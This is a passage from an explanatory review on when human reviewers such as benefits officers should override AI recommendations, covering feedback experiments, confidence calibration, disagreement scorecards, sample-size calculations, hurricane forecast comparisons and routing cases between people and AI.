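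The students who took the 18 quizzes never knew how hard the next one would be. A reviewer is in a better position, because the same AI handles the same kinds of claim week after week. If past records showed that an officer and the AI both usually get 1 out of 10 right on a certain kind of hard claim, the officer would expect this from the start and have no reason to think that the AI had done better. Ordinary experience doesn't provide these records, because officers never learn the results of some decisions or what they would have decided alone.

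Better information may not be enough, because people don't always use it as sensibly as the theory assumes. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study were slow to revise their beliefs about the AI, and the trivia players with a weak partner kept underplacing themselves even though they saw both scores after every set.

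## Which feedback improves reviewers' decisions to override

An office can give reviewers feedback that they don't get from ordinary work with an AI. It could tell a benefits officer how often the officer is right, how often the AI is right, or which of them was right each time they disagreed. Only the record of disagreements directly describes the cases in which overriding could change the outcome.

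On the easy claims from the earlier example, the officer gets 90% right and the AI gets 95%. An officer who learns only their own figure may assume they are more accurate than the AI. Moore and Small's students also learned only their own score, and difficulty then distorted their placement even more. An officer who learns only the AI's figure still has to guess their own. If they learn both figures, from the same claims, they know the AI is more accurate and they should usually accept its recommendation. But they still don't know how often they are right when they and the AI disagree, which was 32% of the time when their errors were independent and 22% when they shared many of them.

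Experiments have mostly tested feedback about people's own accuracy, sometimes combined with information about the AI. Some recent experiments have tested explanations of how the AI works.

### A tutorial that showed people their mistakes

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their choice. They answered two sets of six questions, with four more in between. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set.

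The table divides participants by how they estimated their score on the first set.

| Estimate of own score | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Took the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
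| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less and made harmful overrides more often. He et al. conclude that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on AI.

However, the comparison partly builds in that result. Suppose two people each estimate that they got four questions right. One accepts a correct recommendation and scores four, so their estimate is accurate. The other rejects the same recommendation and scores three, which makes them an overestimator. Harmful overrides can therefore produce overestimation as well as result from it. Participants were also estimating a score they had achieved with the AI's help, so their estimates don't show how they thought they compared with the AI.

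About half the participants received a tutorial on the four middle questions. They saw the correct answer beside their own and the AI's, and an explanation of the mistake if they had chosen wrongly. The others answered the same questions without feedback. The next table shows what changed for the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score.

| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
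|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Final answers correct after a disagreement | 27% | 41% | 68% | 44% |
| Took the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

People who had overrated themselves seemed to improve, but none of their gains met the researchers' threshold for significance. People who had underrated themselves got much worse, and all four of their losses met that threshold. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have convinced them that they were better than the AI, or made them trust the AI less by showing its mistakes. The AI was right on only two of the four tutorial questions, compared with two-thirds of the other questions, so the tutorial understated its accuracy.

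Luck could explain much of both changes. Someone who scores higher than they expected on six questions was probably lucky, and will tend to score lower next time with or without a tutorial. Both groups moved towards the 57% average for all participants. The researchers did not check how much the scores of similar people changed without the tutorial. The same doubt applies to their finding that the tutorial improved self-assessment. The average error in people's estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but this comparison excluded everyone whose first estimate was accurate, so the average error was likely to shrink anyway.

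A fairer test compares everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups. On the second set of questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The researchers believe it helped some people and harmed others, but it may have had very little effect.

### Practice at judging one's own confidence

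Reviewers need to know when they are likely to be right, as well as how often. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this self-knowledge. Their participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the same task Spitzer and Holstein used, and said how confident they were in each answer.

To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers grouped answers with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If an officer is 90% confident in ten decisions and gets seven right, the gap is 20 percentage points. If they are 60% confident in another ten and get six right, the gap is zero. The average gap is then 10 points. A smaller average gap means that confidence matches accuracy more closely.

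In the first study, 94 people worked with an AI. Those with larger gaps were more often wrong both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 241 people, who worked without an AI, to one of three interventions or a control group. Before people in one group stated their confidence in an answer, the researchers asked them why it might be wrong. A second group bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group did 20 practice cases in which they saw the correct answers and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and then saw a summary of their record.

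| Intervention | Accuracy without AI | Match between confidence and accuracy | Reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering why the answer might be wrong | Improved | Improved | Not tested |
| Betting on answers | Improved | No significant change | Not tested |
| Feedback on 20 practice cases | Improved | Improved | Fewer wrong decisions when the AI was right, no significant change when it was wrong |

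Asking people why they might be wrong helped them judge their own confidence better, but they found it demanding. The control group was the worst at judging its confidence, yet it rated that confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. An office therefore can't find out which reviewers need feedback by asking them whether they know their own limits.

The third study tested only the practice feedback with an AI. Of the participants, 57 received the feedback and 60 did not. All 117 then gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who received feedback averaged 78% correct on their first answers, and their final answers were also more accurate than the AI's. Without feedback, neither first nor final answers were more accurate than the AI's.

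Better overrides may explain little of this gain in accuracy. The feedback group had practised on 20 cases with correct answers, while the others had seen only a short demonstration, so the feedback group may have become better at judging incomes. Better first answers would also lead to fewer wrong decisions when the AI was right, even if people treated disagreements as before. Ma and colleagues found that feedback made no significant difference to accuracy in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

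The feedback led people who disagreed with the AI to choose the answer held with higher confidence more often, whether it was their own or the AI's. This is the override rule applied to a single case. An officer who is 70% sure that a claimant is eligible would accept a refusal from an AI that is 80% sure the claimant is not. But the rule fails when the AI is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Participants who had received feedback made more errors than the others on those cases and fewer on the rest. If an AI's confidence is a good guide overall, the rule should help more often than it hurts. An office that trained its reviewers to follow the rule without first checking that the AI's confidence scores are reliable could make their decisions worse.

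### Explaining how the AI reaches its predictions

People can also revise their opinion of their own ability without learning any results. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, professionals chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Half first saw charts of how the AI used each piece of information, such as how an apartment's size affected the AI's price estimate. Nobody learned how accurate they or the AI had been until the end.

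In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the actual price.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Believed own accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual own accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Believed accuracy of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Apartments delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error after delegation | €335,426 | €183,929 |

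The explanation reduced how much the agents overestimated themselves, from about 43 percentage points to 29. They did not become significantly better at predicting prices, and their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly. But they went from thinking they were about 10 points behind the AI to thinking they were 25 points behind, and they delegated more. This almost halved the average error, although the error would have been lower still, at €113,524, if the AI had made every prediction.

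In the second experiment, 152 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Explanations again reduced overestimation, from 11.8 points to 4.2, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The researchers also divided the loans by how accurately an earlier group of people had predicted their repayment without help.

| | Easier loans | Harder loans |
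|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without an explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with an explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without an explanation, people were underconfident on the easier loans and overconfident on the harder ones, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts for people's beliefs about their own scores. The explanation reduced confidence on both. This helped on the harder loans, where people had been about 21 points too confident, but it increased their underconfidence on the easier ones from about 11 points to 14. The harm was small here because the explanation did not significantly change how often people delegated the easier loans. It could still do more harm to a reviewer who already underrates themselves.

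Confidence fell mainly among people who thought that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. That is a weak reason to doubt oneself, because an AI that had learned a false pattern could lower people's confidence just as much. Explanations may also help by revealing which facts an AI lacks, as the list of features did for people who forecast demand. But participants in both experiments had to decide without seeing the AI's prediction, so the effect on overrides is an inference.

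### A scorecard of disagreements

To learn how their ability compares with the AI's, reviewers need a record of how both did on the same cases. An office that reviews claims could keep one by having the officer record an answer to each claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, then make a final decision after seeing it. Once the correct answer is known, the office would add it to the record and report the disagreements between officer and AI separately for each kind of claim.

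Recording the first answer matters because people are poor at working out afterwards what they contributed. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a work retreat. One of their two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and receiving it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice, and the people who chose to get or use it often didn't notice the omission.

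The office should sort claims into easy and hard using facts it knows in advance, such as the number of employers or whether records conflict, rather than how the officer felt or performed. The table shows a scorecard with invented figures that match the accuracies used earlier.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 430 | 1,530 |
| Disagreements | 60 | 750 |
| Officer's first answer was right | 19 | 413 |
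| AI was right | 41 | 337 |
| Helpful overrides | 13 | 150 |
| Harmful overrides | 27 | 100 |
| Missed overrides | 6 | 263 |
| Correct acceptances | 14 | 237 |

On the easy claims, the officer was right in 19 of 60 disagreements and would have done better to accept every recommendation. The officer overrode the recommendation in 40 of these disagreements and was right in 13, or about a third. In the 20 where the officer accepted it, their first answer had been right in 6, which is almost the same proportion. So this officer showed no skill at choosing which easy claims to override.

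On the hard claims, the officer was right in 55% of disagreements but overrode the AI in only a third of them. Their overrides were right 60% of the time, so they could tell to some extent which of their answers were better. But when they accepted the AI's answer, their own first answer had still been right in 263 of 500 cases, or 53%, so they should have trusted themselves more.

The office should also ask the officer to estimate both scores before showing them the results. An officer who overrode easy claims because they thought they were better than the AI needs to see the scores. The list of harmful overrides may be more useful to an officer who knew the AI was better but still trusted their own reading of each claim.

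None of the experiments in this section tested a scorecard like this, and other evidence gives some reason for caution. The trivia players with a weak partner still underplaced themselves when they saw both scores. But they saw only totals, and a list of the specific disagreements they had won might have been harder to ignore.

### How many cases a scorecard needs

Feedback based on only a few disagreements can mislead reviewers. On the hard claims, the officer's true chance of being right in a disagreement is about 0.55. After 20 disagreements, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the AI will have been right in more than half of them. An officer who saw that result could wrongly conclude that they should defer to the AI on these claims.

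We can estimate how many disagreements would show that the officer's true rate, r, differs from one half. Suppose the office wants no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. A standard approximation gives:

disagreements needed = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(r × (1 − r))) / (r − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. On the easy claims, r is 0.045 / 0.14, or 0.321. The expression in square brackets is then (0.98 + 0.39) / 0.179, or about 7.7, leaving out the minus sign because squaring removes it. Its square is about 59, which we round up to 60. Since the officer and the AI disagree on 14% of easy claims, the office needs about 430 easy claims to get 60 disagreements.

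| | Easy claims | Easy claims with many shared errors | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's chance of being right in a disagreement | 0.321 | 0.222 | 0.551 |
| Disagreements needed | 60 | 23 | 750 |
| Share of claims with a disagreement | 14% | 9% | 49% |
| Claims needed | 430 | 260 | 1,530 |

In all three columns, the officer and the AI are 5 percentage points apart in accuracy, but the number of claims needed varies about sixfold. On the hard claims, the officer and the AI each win many disagreements, so it takes a long time to see who wins more. When they share many errors, they disagree less often, but each disagreement is more informative. (An exact test would need slightly more disagreements, particularly where the number is small.)

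An officer who decided 20 claims of each kind a week would need about five months for the easy claims and a year and a half for the hard ones. Pooling several officers' results would give an answer sooner, but it would show only how they compare with the AI on average. An average would have misled the few bail judges who did better than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study.

While the data accumulate, the office can show a range with each result. If an officer has been right in 6 of 20 disagreements, their true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. Most of that range favours the AI, but it does not quite rule out an even match. The officer could reasonably defer a little more, but should not conclude that their judgement is worthless.

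### Hurricanes and benefit claims

Some reviewers, such as hurricane forecasters, get their results within days and can measure the error in every forecast of a storm's path in nautical miles. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind AI model. By early September 2026, the AI had predicted storms' paths more accurately that season, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, but had only kept pace with the official forecasts of storm strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI also came first for storm paths in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second.

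These scores would give a forecaster good reason to defer to the AI on a storm's path five days ahead, but less reason to defer on the storm's strength. A single score for forecasting overall would not show that difference.

However, the scores do not show how good the forecasters are without the AI. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, so the official forecast is closer to a reviewer's final decision than to their first answer. Comparing it with the AI's forecast shows whether the center's departures from the AI help on the whole. In a benefits office, the same comparison would give the number of helpful overrides minus the number of harmful ones. To learn how good they are without the AI, forecasters would have to record a forecast before looking at the AI's.

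A record also applies only to the AI it covers. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, notes that AI hurricane models differ from one another, so DeepMind's success is not a reason to trust its competitors. If an office replaces its AI but has recorded its officers' first answers and the eventual outcomes, it can run the new AI on the old claims and compare its answers with the officers' straight away. It must first check that the developer didn't train the new AI on those claims.

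In many jobs, the correct answer becomes known only years later or never. An office can instead mix test cases with known answers, such as thoroughly investigated past claims, into officers' ordinary work. It should choose the claims to investigate at random from both payments and refusals, because appeals mostly reveal mistaken refusals. Every officer can judge the same test cases, so the office only has to pay for each investigation once.

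It is easy to choose the wrong mix of test cases, because a trainer may want to include many of the AI's mistakes so that officers learn to spot them. Suppose the trainer picks 100 easy claims, and the AI is wrong on 50 of them instead of the usual 5. If an officer gets 90% of each half right, the officer will be right and the AI wrong on 45 claims, and the reverse will be true on 5. The officer will be right in 90% of the disagreements, compared with 32% in ordinary work. The training would teach officers to override the AI on easy claims, where they should accept its recommendation. The tutorial by He and colleagues had a milder version of this problem.

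Test cases can also make officers look worse than they are, because an officer working from an archived file can't telephone an employer or notice that a claimant seems confused about a question. If officers are most useful when they have private information, the office should add what earlier officers learned from such calls and conversations to the test file, but show it to the AI only if the AI would normally have it.

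### Routing cases instead of training reviewers

All this is a lot of work, and an office might do better to let the AI decide when it is confident and send only the remaining cases to people. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, this worked better than having people make every decision with the AI's help.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of work, including science questions, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. They collected answers and confidence ratings from more than 420 people recruited online and from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. On the 952 questions used for the main test, the AI got 68.9% right and the majority answer of three people got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, but the experiment was far too small to establish a 0.4-point improvement over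 the AI alone.

Routing could not help much, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Routing also missed most of those questions. The AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks its confidence gave no useful information. People may be able to help on those tasks, since on one set of them they got 83.3% right and the AI got 81.7%.

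Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, mostly helped them accept its correct answers rather than override its wrong ones. The researchers tested this on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

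These results are better evidence that the AI outperforms people than that routing outperforms training. The participants were not experts, and any rule that had sent most questions to the AI would have beaten them. Xu and colleagues did not train them or show them their record against the AI, so the experiment did not compare routing with feedback.

Routing also depends on knowing whether people or the AI are better at each kind of case. The researchers noticed that people were good at recognising manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. An office could route cases by kind instead of by the AI's confidence, but it would need a scorecard to find these differences. In the example, the easy claims would go to the AI and the hard ones to the officer, who could still see the AI's recommendation.

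An office can't always hand over the decision to the AI, because the law may require that a person be able to override it. Even where it can, the remaining reviewers will see different cases than before. An officer who was right in a third of disagreements over easy claims might be right in more than half of those over the claims the AI sends on. An officer who relied on the old record would defer too much, so the office would have to start a new one for the current cases.
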